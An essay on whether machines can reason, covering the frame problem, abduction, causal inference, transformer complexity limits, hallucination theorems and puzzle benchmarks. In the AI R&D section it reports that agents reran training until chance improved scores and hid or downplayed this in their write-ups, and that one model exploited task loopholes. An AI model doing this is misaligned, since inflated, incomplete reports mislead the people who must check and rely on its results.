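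This kind of system has a long history. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace two opposed visions of the computer back to the early 1950s in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They quote David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, who studied neural networks, as saying that information is "better thought of as 'evoked' than 'found'". A network's weights take part in the calculation, so the network doesn't have to look through stored facts as R2D1 did.

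The transformers behind current language models also have a mechanism for selecting context, called attention. The network divides a text into short pieces, roughly words, and calculates three lists of numbers for each: a query, a key and a value. To process the current word, it compares that word's query with the key of each word so far, which gives each a score, s. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (these are separate from the trained weights):

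weight of word i = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

The result is a weighted average of the values. Suppose a model is working out where the bomb is now from only three earlier words: "wagon", with a score of 4, "pulled", with 3, and "white", from a remark about the walls, with 0. Their weights are then about 72%, 27% and 1%. The colour of the walls has almost no influence, although the model has not proved anything about the walls. A real model repeats this many times with different queries and keys.

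In standard attention, the network compares the current word with every earlier word in the text. But each comparison is a short piece of arithmetic, and the hardware does many at once, so the network never has to reason about whether each fact matters.

No one supplies a rule for relevance either. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries and keys so that the model predicts text better, and no frame has to be chosen before the system can start. This removes Dreyfus's regress as he stated it. It also partly answers Dennett's complaint that programs built on stereotyped situations could not learn from their errors without a designer's help.

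Fodor wanted an account of how a thinker draws on whatever happens to be relevant, however remote, and the attention mechanism does not provide one. A trained network can give a high weight to the wrong word, and it cannot attend to something missing from both its input and its training. Some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. But the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is explicitly about machines that store sentence-like descriptions of the world, and a language model is a different kind of machine.

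### Borrowed relevance

People who talk to each other rely on a common ground of shared facts. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that language models learn the patterns of words that this common ground produces but have no common ground themselves. A model may therefore switch background assumptions partway through an utterance, as long as the words still form an acceptable pattern. On this view, hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are one kind of common-ground failure.

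*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes the same borrowing more favourably. Sentences about cups falling off tables after someone pushed them link "push" with "fall", and a model trained on enough such sentences gains a vast store of everyday causal knowledge that nobody has stated explicitly. The paper adds that one may still argue that knowledge drawn only from text is fragile and incomplete.

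An obvious worry is that people seldom write down what everyone knows. Dennett mentions that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that opening a refrigerator does not cause a nuclear explosion in the kitchen, facts that few people have any reason to state. But a system can learn from what text leaves out. If thousands of descriptions of sandwich-making never mention a knife dissolving, a system that predicts text well has grounds to predict that the knife will survive. The worry is more serious for things that people do without describing them, such as judging how hard to press a violin bow at a given moment. More text of the usual kind would not help much there, though recordings and practice might.

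A model's sense of relevance can be good even if it is borrowed from people. Children also learn from others what to pay attention to. The critics' claim can be tested if it predicts that models will fail more often on unfamiliar combinations of objects and events, where the borrowed patterns give less guidance.

Some failures of language models resemble the classical problems of reasoning about actions. *ProRAC* (2025) tested a method in which a language model works through a series of actions and updates its description of the situation as it goes. Both this method and those it was compared with made some mistakes closely related to three of these problems: tracking what an action leaves unchanged (the frame problem), its indirect effects (ramification) and the conditions it requires (qualification). Training had therefore not eliminated these difficulties. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V3,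 dates from 2024, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of mistake language models make than about how often the strongest current models make them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into a written prompt, which models had to answer without worked examples. Such a prompt can test whether a model separates relevant from irrelevant facts on the page, but not the whole of the wider problem, because the prompt's writer has already chosen which facts to mention. R1, the robot in Dennett's story, had to choose from everything in its memory. The answer may also have been in the models' training data, since the story has been in print since the 1980s.

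A system that can act can get information that text doesn't supply. The coding agents that coped with rare programming languages, for example, could run their programs and correct them, which is closer to the learning by trial that Dreyfus described than to looking up facts. *AI and World Models* also proposes giving language models world models and a capacity for common ground. This change of design would make no sense if the obstacle lay in computation itself.

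## Whether machines can form new hypotheses and reason about causes

In 1868 astronomers saw a bright yellow line in the sun's light that matched no known element. The English astronomer Norman Lockyer attributed it to an element that nobody had found on Earth, which he called helium. Others suspected hydrogen in an unusual state. In 1895 the chemist William Ramsay found helium in a uranium ore.

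People had to think up this explanation, judge it against its rivals, and test it. Critics who say that machines cannot form hypotheses usually mean that machines cannot think them up, but much of the recent evidence is about judging and testing them.

### Larson on abduction

The American computer scientist Erik Larson put abduction at the centre of his case against confident forecasts of AI in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues roughly as follows:

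1. Everyday thought and science both depend on abduction.
2. Abduction reduces to neither deduction nor induction.
3. Early AI programs worked by deduction, and machine learning works by induction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. So no existing line of AI research leads to general intelligence.

Larson leaves open whether a machine could ever have general intelligence. He denies that it is inevitable, because it would depend on a conceptual discovery that nobody can predict.

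He is right that the kinds of inference differ. "If the sun contained helium, its light would have this line; it has this line; so the sun contains helium" is not a valid deduction, because something else could produce the line. Induction from past sightings predicts only that the line will be there tomorrow, and neither deduction nor induction introduces the idea of a new element.

But a computer that follows fixed rules at every step can still make inferences that are not deductions. A weather program does only fixed arithmetic, yet its forecast is not a deduction, because it can be wrong even when all the data are right. A program made of rule-bound steps could likewise guess at explanations.

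Guessing is easy if the guesses don't have to be good. A short program can print every string of letters and spaces in order of length, and it will eventually print "the sun contains an unknown element", but there are about 10<sup>50</sup> strings of that length alone. A scientist needs a method that reaches promising ideas early, and Larson argues that nobody knows how to program such a method.

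Nobody knows how to write rules for abduction, but nobody knows how to write rules for recognising strawberries either, and neural networks learned to do that. A language model given a description of a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton can suggest a hungry housemate, although nobody programmed it with a theory of abduction. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) count abduction among the kinds of reasoning that seem to come easily to such models. Even if the training process is inductive, the trained network may not be limited to induction.

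Larson's argument is stronger for explanations that resemble nothing in the training text. It is hard to say how often science needs such explanations. Even Lockyer had a precedent, since chemists had discovered caesium and rubidium from unfamiliar spectral lines a few years earlier.

### Beliefs ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that new knowledge starts with a belief that goes beyond the available evidence, which they call a "data-belief asymmetry". Someone with such a belief has a causal theory that suggests experiments, and those experiments produce new data. They say AI is backward-looking because it predicts from past data.

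They imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, nearly all of which puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. They think a language model judges truth by how often a claim appears, so they expect this one to dismiss Galileo as deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a respected astronomer.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that flying machines were impossible because no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed that they were impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, died attempting to fly in 1896. After Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of crowds in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's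 failure. Felin and Holweg conclude that nobody who matched belief to evidence would have expected the Wrights to succeed.

They admit that they chose this case "opportunistically". Inventors of perpetual motion machines also held beliefs that went beyond the evidence, and they were wrong. We can't know whether such beliefs are a good route to knowledge without counting the failures too. The imaginary model could not distinguish Galileo's idea from Brahe's, and holding such beliefs does not help anyone do so.

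An inventor does not need to believe that an experiment will succeed in order to try it. Suppose she thinks a flying machine has a 5% chance of working, and success would be worth 100 times the cost of trying. On average the attempt returns five times its cost, so it is worth making even though it will probably fail. A program can make this calculation. The Wright brothers also relied heavily on data, including Lilienthal's notes and their own wind-tunnel measurements.

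Current language models do more than count how often a claim appears. Even a model trained on the texts of 1633 would have to predict Galileo's arguments when it continued a text by Galileo. Developers also train models on problems where a program checks the answer, as Kempt and Lavie describe, so a popular wrong answer earns no reward. This training works only where someone can build a checker, so it would not have settled the dispute about the planets.

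Felin and Holweg have a better point about how much data machines need. A child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while the largest language models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion, some 350,000 times as many. The models learn far less efficiently, but this does not show that they cannot produce anything new. Felin and Holweg allow in a note that future AI might replicate the reasoning they describe. Kempt and Lavie add that most people do not usually reason about causes the way Newton did, so it is odd to demand this of every machine.

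### A proof that algorithms cannot create

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities". They offer a formal proof that no algorithm can show functional capabilities it did not have at the start. They accept that AI can combine and rearrange its existing capabilities, but conclude that it can never be truly creative in science, art or even sport.

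The claim that a machine has only the capabilities already present in its program is false if "already present" means explicitly listed. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a finite rulebook for multiplying any two numbers. Because there are infinitely many pairs of numbers, the rulebook must contain a general method, which gives correct answers to questions that appear nowhere in it.

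If a program counts as having a capability whenever it would eventually show it given suitable input, the claim that the capability is present is true by definition and rules out very little. For example, a short program can work through every possible proof from the axioms of set theory. Every theorem that follows from those axioms is "present" in the program, including some that no one has thought of. A mathematician who found one of those in the printout would still learn something new.

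*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) discusses an even more extreme case from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber: a compact program that runs all computable universes side by side. In this sense of "present", every capability that any algorithm could have is present in the program. The paper rightly denies that such a listing is open-ended intelligence, since the program cannot pick out anything worth attention. But the proof is supposed to be about creating capabilities, and this objection is only about choosing among them.

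The exception for combinations weakens the conclusion further. Every book is a combination of letters, and every program is a combination of a few basic instructions. Unless the definition excludes some combinations for an independent reason, an AI that only rearranged what it already had could still write a new theory of gravity.

The argument would also apply to people. A newborn has a brain and some ways of learning, but knows no physics. If a learner already has every capability that the right experience could bring out, then the newborn Einstein already had general relativity and created nothing. If experience can add capabilities to a person, the proof needs a reason why it cannot add them to a program that reads and experiments. Mappouras and Rossides discuss what their result means for the origins of human intelligence. But anyone who answers that human minds are not algorithms needs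 a separate argument, and Lucas and Penrose tried and failed to supply one.

*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) instead defines a machine as creative to the extent that it can represent its surroundings, identify conflicts, intervene, observe the consequences and revise what it knows. Under this definition, creativity comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it.

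### Pearl's three levels

LeConte noticed correctly that heavy birds do not fly, and wrongly inferred what would happen if somebody built a heavy machine with an engine. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why* (2018), sort questions about causes into three levels:

- *Association* is about what one observation tells us about another. How often do people who take a certain drug recover? In symbols, this is P(recovery | drug).
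- *Intervention* is about what would happen if somebody acted. How often would people recover if doctors gave all of them the drug? Pearl writes this as P(recovery | do(drug)).
- *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened otherwise. Would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?

Data about associations do not, by themselves, answer questions about interventions. Here are invented figures for 200 patients:

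| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Severe illness | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) | 72 of 100 recovered (72%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug did worse. Yet in each group they did better, by ten percentage points. The overall figures mislead because doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. Half of the 200 patients were mildly ill and half severely ill. If severity is the only thing that influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, then giving it to everybody would produce a recovery rate of

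½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%

and giving it to nobody would produce

½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%.

So the drug helps.

The same numbers could have arisen in a different way. A coin toss could have decided who took the drug, and the two rows could show whether a patient's blood pressure was normal or dangerously high a week later. In that case, the drug pushed most of the people who took it into the dangerous group, so the overall comparison is the right one and the drug is harmful. A researcher could not tell which case was true by collecting more data of the same kind. They would have to know what affected what, either from background knowledge or from an experiment.

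Experiments may not answer counterfactual questions either. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 70% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 60% of those who don't. The drug might save 10% of patients and harm nobody, in which case everyone who took it and died would have died anyway. Or it might save 40% and kill 30%, while the remaining 30% survive either way. The trial would give the same result, but everyone who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

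### Reading about experiments and running them

Pearl thought in 2018 that the machine-learning systems of the time worked only at the level of association. This is a serious limit for a system that learns only from patient records like those in the table. But text includes reports of experiments, and a language model can learn from a report that a drug worked in a randomised trial, just as people who have never run a trial do. Felin and Holweg agree that people rightly take much of their knowledge from others in this way. But reports can be wrong, as Kelvin was about flight, and they may not help with a question that nobody has tested.

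A system that can act can also gather evidence about causes by intervening, as a coding agent does when it changes one line of a program, runs it again and finds that an error has gone. In software, unlike in medicine, the agent can restore the exact starting conditions, including any random numbers, and repeat the run with a single change. This answers the counterfactual question of what would have happened in that run if only that one thing had been different.

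Felin and Holweg consider intervening in the world to produce new data a distinctive feature of human thought. Engineers can give a machine the chance to do this by connecting it to tools, but the machine still has to choose informative experiments and interpret the results honestly.

### AI systems as AI researchers

AI research is a convenient field for testing whether machines can form new hypotheses, since most of its experiments run on computers. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

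The research group Epoch AI has since tested whether AI agents could do the whole job (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human method they had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

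Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. The figure was 15% when counting only legitimate gains and comparing at similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. In Pearl's terms, the models had intervened and then credited their methods with improvements that came from luck.

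Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read about SDPO during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 started with SDPO, which was a good hypothesis, but dropped it after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task, and Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the original paper, so a lack of ideas was only part of the problem.

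Epoch picked this one invention knowing it had succeeded, much as Felin and Holweg picked the Wrights. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. But the inflated write-ups are a problem regardless of how humans would have done, because somebody has to check every result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished human work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both papers. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. The study came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team recorded its predictions before the runs. Two cases are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard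 to please. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a broader test with a similar outcome. Five models had to devise their own experiments and measures of success for 25 research challenges, and all five fell below the target.

Agents do much better when someone else defines success. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of a small image-recognition network. Fable 5 did best but also stood out for exploiting loopholes in the task. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI method made part of the code behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set that task called the strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The same post credits people with deeper ideas such as Muon, a training technique that cut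 a small language model's training time by 21%.

A system can use a clear score to decide which of its ideas to keep, and a proof checker serves the same purpose for the new mathematics that AI has produced. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks mostly use tasks with such clear feedback, so they can miss what open-ended research requires.

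AI companies report more progress in their own laboratories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But Anthropic described Claude's part as incremental work between major changes of approach, and the percentage counts all decisions equally, including those to change approach.

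Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a machine or a person chose what to study. Suppose AI agents search DNA databases and pick out an enzyme system that nobody has described in print, but a team of biologists had already found it and discussed it with the same AI. Two teams can reach the same result independently, as Adams and Leverrier did with Neptune. If the agents had no help, they picked out something in a vast amount of data that specialists also considered worth studying, but if people told them where to look, those people did part of the choosing. In either case, finding out what the enzymes do would take laboratory experiments as well as database searches.

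## What language models can and cannot compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely what a transformer can compute. They have found that its architecture probably prevents it from following a long series of steps that each depend on the one before if it has to answer at once. Letting it write down intermediate steps first removes this limit in theory, but trained models still make mistakes when the series is long.

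### A fixed number of layers

A transformer produces text one token (roughly a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer works on every position in the text at once and uses only the results of the layer below. A longer text requires more arithmetic within each layer but no more layers, so a model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work for each token, whether the text so far has ten words or a hundred thousand.

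This design suits modern chips, which do many calculations at once, and so makes it practical to train very large models. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) trace the transformer's limits to this design. They expect any other design that engineers can train at the same scale to have similar limits.

To state the limit exactly, computer scientists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which works out one bit from other bits, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

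- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
- The gates compute "and", "or", "not" or "majority", which means checking whether more than half of the incoming bits are ones.

Such circuits can do quite a lot, including multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. A small circuit of fixed depth can imitate each layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention takes averages.

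### Following the cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 3, stays there, moves to 4 and returns to 1. Most people would follow the swaps one at a time, so 1,000 swaps would take 1,000 steps, far more than the number of layers in a model.

A much quicker parallel method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs. The first two together send the cup in 1 to 3, 3 to 1, 2 to 5 and 5 to 2. The last two send 1 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 1. Combining these results shows that the ball goes from 1 to 3 and back to 1. Each round halves the length of the list, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20.

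The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the list, but for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for this method. Most complexity theorists believe that circuits of fixed depth have no better method for five cups. They do have one for three or four, which is why the example uses five. The limit is mild, because a model with enough layers for 20 rounds could, with the right weights, follow a million swaps without writing anything.

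The task becomes easy if the model writes down where the ball is after each swap: 3, 3, 4, 1. To write the next number, it only has to find the last number and the next swap, which a few layers can do. Every token it writes goes back in as input, so the results of one pass through the layers are available to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a task of this kind, in which each written step is the combined result of the rearrangements so far.

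### How much a chain of thought adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of steps it may write. The table combines the paper's results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems, meaning those that can be solved in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input length n.

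| Written steps, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About n | Following the cups, and anything else that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass |
| About n<sup>2</sup> | Also whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets |
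| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine overwrites the squares of its tape, whereas a transformer can only add to its text. So at each step the transformer writes down what the machine would do: which symbol it prints, which way it moves and which state it enters. To find out what is on the current square, it

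1. adds up all the moves so far, which gives the scanner's position;
2. finds the most recent step at which the scanner was in that position;
3. reads which symbol the machine printed then.

A transformer can simulate each step of a Turing machine by writing one step. If a transformer writes t steps on an input of length n, an ordinary computer can simulate it in roughly t<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup> steps. Together, these facts show that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

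Both the limit and its removal depend on assumptions. The standard results let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to number every position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens). With a fixed number of bits, a transformer that answers immediately cannot take a majority vote over an arbitrarily long text. More precision does not seem to help much. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the limit still holds at precision far beyond what is practical.

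Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealized form of attention, which divides weight equally among the best-matching tokens, and a slightly non-standard way of rescaling numbers between layers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof shows that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

The largest gap is that nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, so circuits of fixed depth might be able to solve every problem in P. Few experts expect this, but until somebody rules it out, the claim that a transformer cannot follow the cups without written steps remains a well-supported conjecture.

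The match with P does not mean that a chain of thought makes every problem in P practical to solve. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n<sup>3</sup> steps would require a billion passes through a large network. A chain of thought also leaves intractable problems intractable.

### Memory and tools

Real models can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so strictly speaking they have finite memory, as laptops do. An agent that can save notes in a file and read them later has something closer to a Turing machine's tape. Running code helps even more, because a model that has to follow a million swaps can write a short program with a loop and leave all the sequential work to an ordinary computer.

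A model can also do more rounds of computation without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses designs that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. These designs can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds, so the added power comes from the extra rounds rather than the written words.

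Most modern models write intermediate steps before answering, so the TC<sup>0</sup> limit does little to show what AI systems cannot do. It is more useful for explaining why models improved when developers let them write those steps.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Like the universal approximation theorems, these results show only that suitable weights exist. Training may instead find a shortcut that works only for lists of the usual length, or a good method with slightly inaccurate weights.

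Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, study the second possibility. They compare a trained model with an imaginary ideal one that never makes mistakes. They assume that the trained model's attention is very slightly off, that these small errors add up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, their formula becomes

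accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>

At a noise rate of 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. The model uses the same method at every length, but someone who tested it only at lengths 50 and 400 might conclude that it had lost the ability to reason.

Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the results of about 200,000 prompts to three models from 2025, on eight tasks such as reversing a list. It mostly fitted well, although they found systematic deviations in some cases and one complete failure. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so a good fit does not prove that attention errors are the cause. But it offers an alternative to the idea that transformers lack the power to do such tasks at all.

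### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can stop language models from hallucinating. They define a hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable "ground truth" function that gives the right answer to every question. They prove that language models cannot learn all computable functions, so a model used for every kind of problem will get some wrong.

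Proofs like this use the same trick as the proof about the halting problem. If a program can list all the models that a company might train, and can number the questions, then we can define the right answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

This truth is itself computable, because a program can find the right answer to question 5 by running model 5 and choosing a different answer. So some program answers all the questions correctly, though it is not on the list. The theorem therefore does not identify any question that machines must get wrong. Like the Ingenia theorem, it concerns every possible function, while users care about one world, whose facts nobody chose to make a list of models fail. If human brains are computable, people cannot learn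 all computable functions either.

The theorem also does not determine how often a model will be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question. A model might be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks, such as those longer than a million words, and still be right almost every time someone uses it.

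According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), a corollary of the theorem is that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations by checking their work, so they need help from search tools and people. Such help is often useful, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because a model combined with a search engine is still a computable system and the same argument applies to it.

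A model that says "I don't know" when a question has a definite answer is hallucinating under Xu and colleagues' definition, because its output disagrees with the truth, but not in the ordinary sense, because it has not stated anything false. Adam Kalai and colleagues use this distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A system that looks up answers in a checked database, and otherwise says it doesn't know, never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, though it is less useful. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem implies that a trusted system that is never wrong must leave unanswered some questions that people can settle.

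Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination with statistics instead of computability. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

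"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each test and deducting points for errors. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain. One that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 points on average. This works only if the model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. On this account, much hallucination comes from how developers train and test models, which they can change.

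### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 study that made newspaper headlines, Apple researchers used puzzles to test "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before answering (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers chose puzzles because they could make them harder one piece at a time and have a program check every move.

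The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you first move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves required, then

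M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1.

Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is to rearrange stacks of blocks.

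On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

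Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most damaging point was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the study counted them as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. At ten tokens a move, a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the study allowed, and one model had written that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

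Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that the models had failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. A limit on output does not explain a wrong move that early. Lawsen concedes that the failures start well below the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write, but this does not explain illegal moves either.

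The revised paper also defends the ban on writing programs, comparing it to a mathematics exam without a calculator. The ban is reasonable for testing how well a model carries out steps unaided, but the results do not show what an AI system with a computer can do. A correct program is also some evidence that a model knows the method, though weaker evidence for a puzzle this famous, because the solution is probably in the training data.

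Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out the length of the answer as the cause of failure, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Each side was therefore partly right, and the length of a solution is a poor guide to how difficult the puzzle is.

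### Later puzzle results

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) soon got much further with the Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and chose each one by a vote among several model calls. Without the voting, an error rate of one in a thousand would have produced about a thousand mistakes.

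Voting works if errors are rare and random. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that errors in Checker Jumping were concentrated in a few moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never got most moves wrong, but it got these few wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Move-by-move voting solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers a side but none with 15, apparently because the smaller puzzle contained a position that the model kept misjudging. Different models got stuck in different positions, so the difficulty was not in the puzzle itself.

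To fix this, the researchers had the model look eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves, without outside tools. The researchers had given it the strategy, so this tested its ability to carry out a plan, not to devise one.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and again reported sudden drops in accuracy as the puzzles got larger. They argue that a model actually following an algorithm would get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop suggests pattern matching.

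Their own estimate for the Tower of Hanoi suggests otherwise. They assume that if each move is right with probability p, a whole solution is right with probability p raised to the number of moves. At 99.8% accuracy per move, that gives 78% for seven disks, 13% for ten and 0.03% for twelve. A careful person who followed the right method but slipped once in 500 moves would "collapse" in the same way. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the sizes at which the earlier ones failed are already out of date.

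### Are the written steps reasoning?

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that a system can have this ability purely by virtue of how it behaves. By learning to imitate people who think aloud, reasoning models became able to try an approach, notice an error and build on their own earlier text. People also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and often use a method without understanding why it works.

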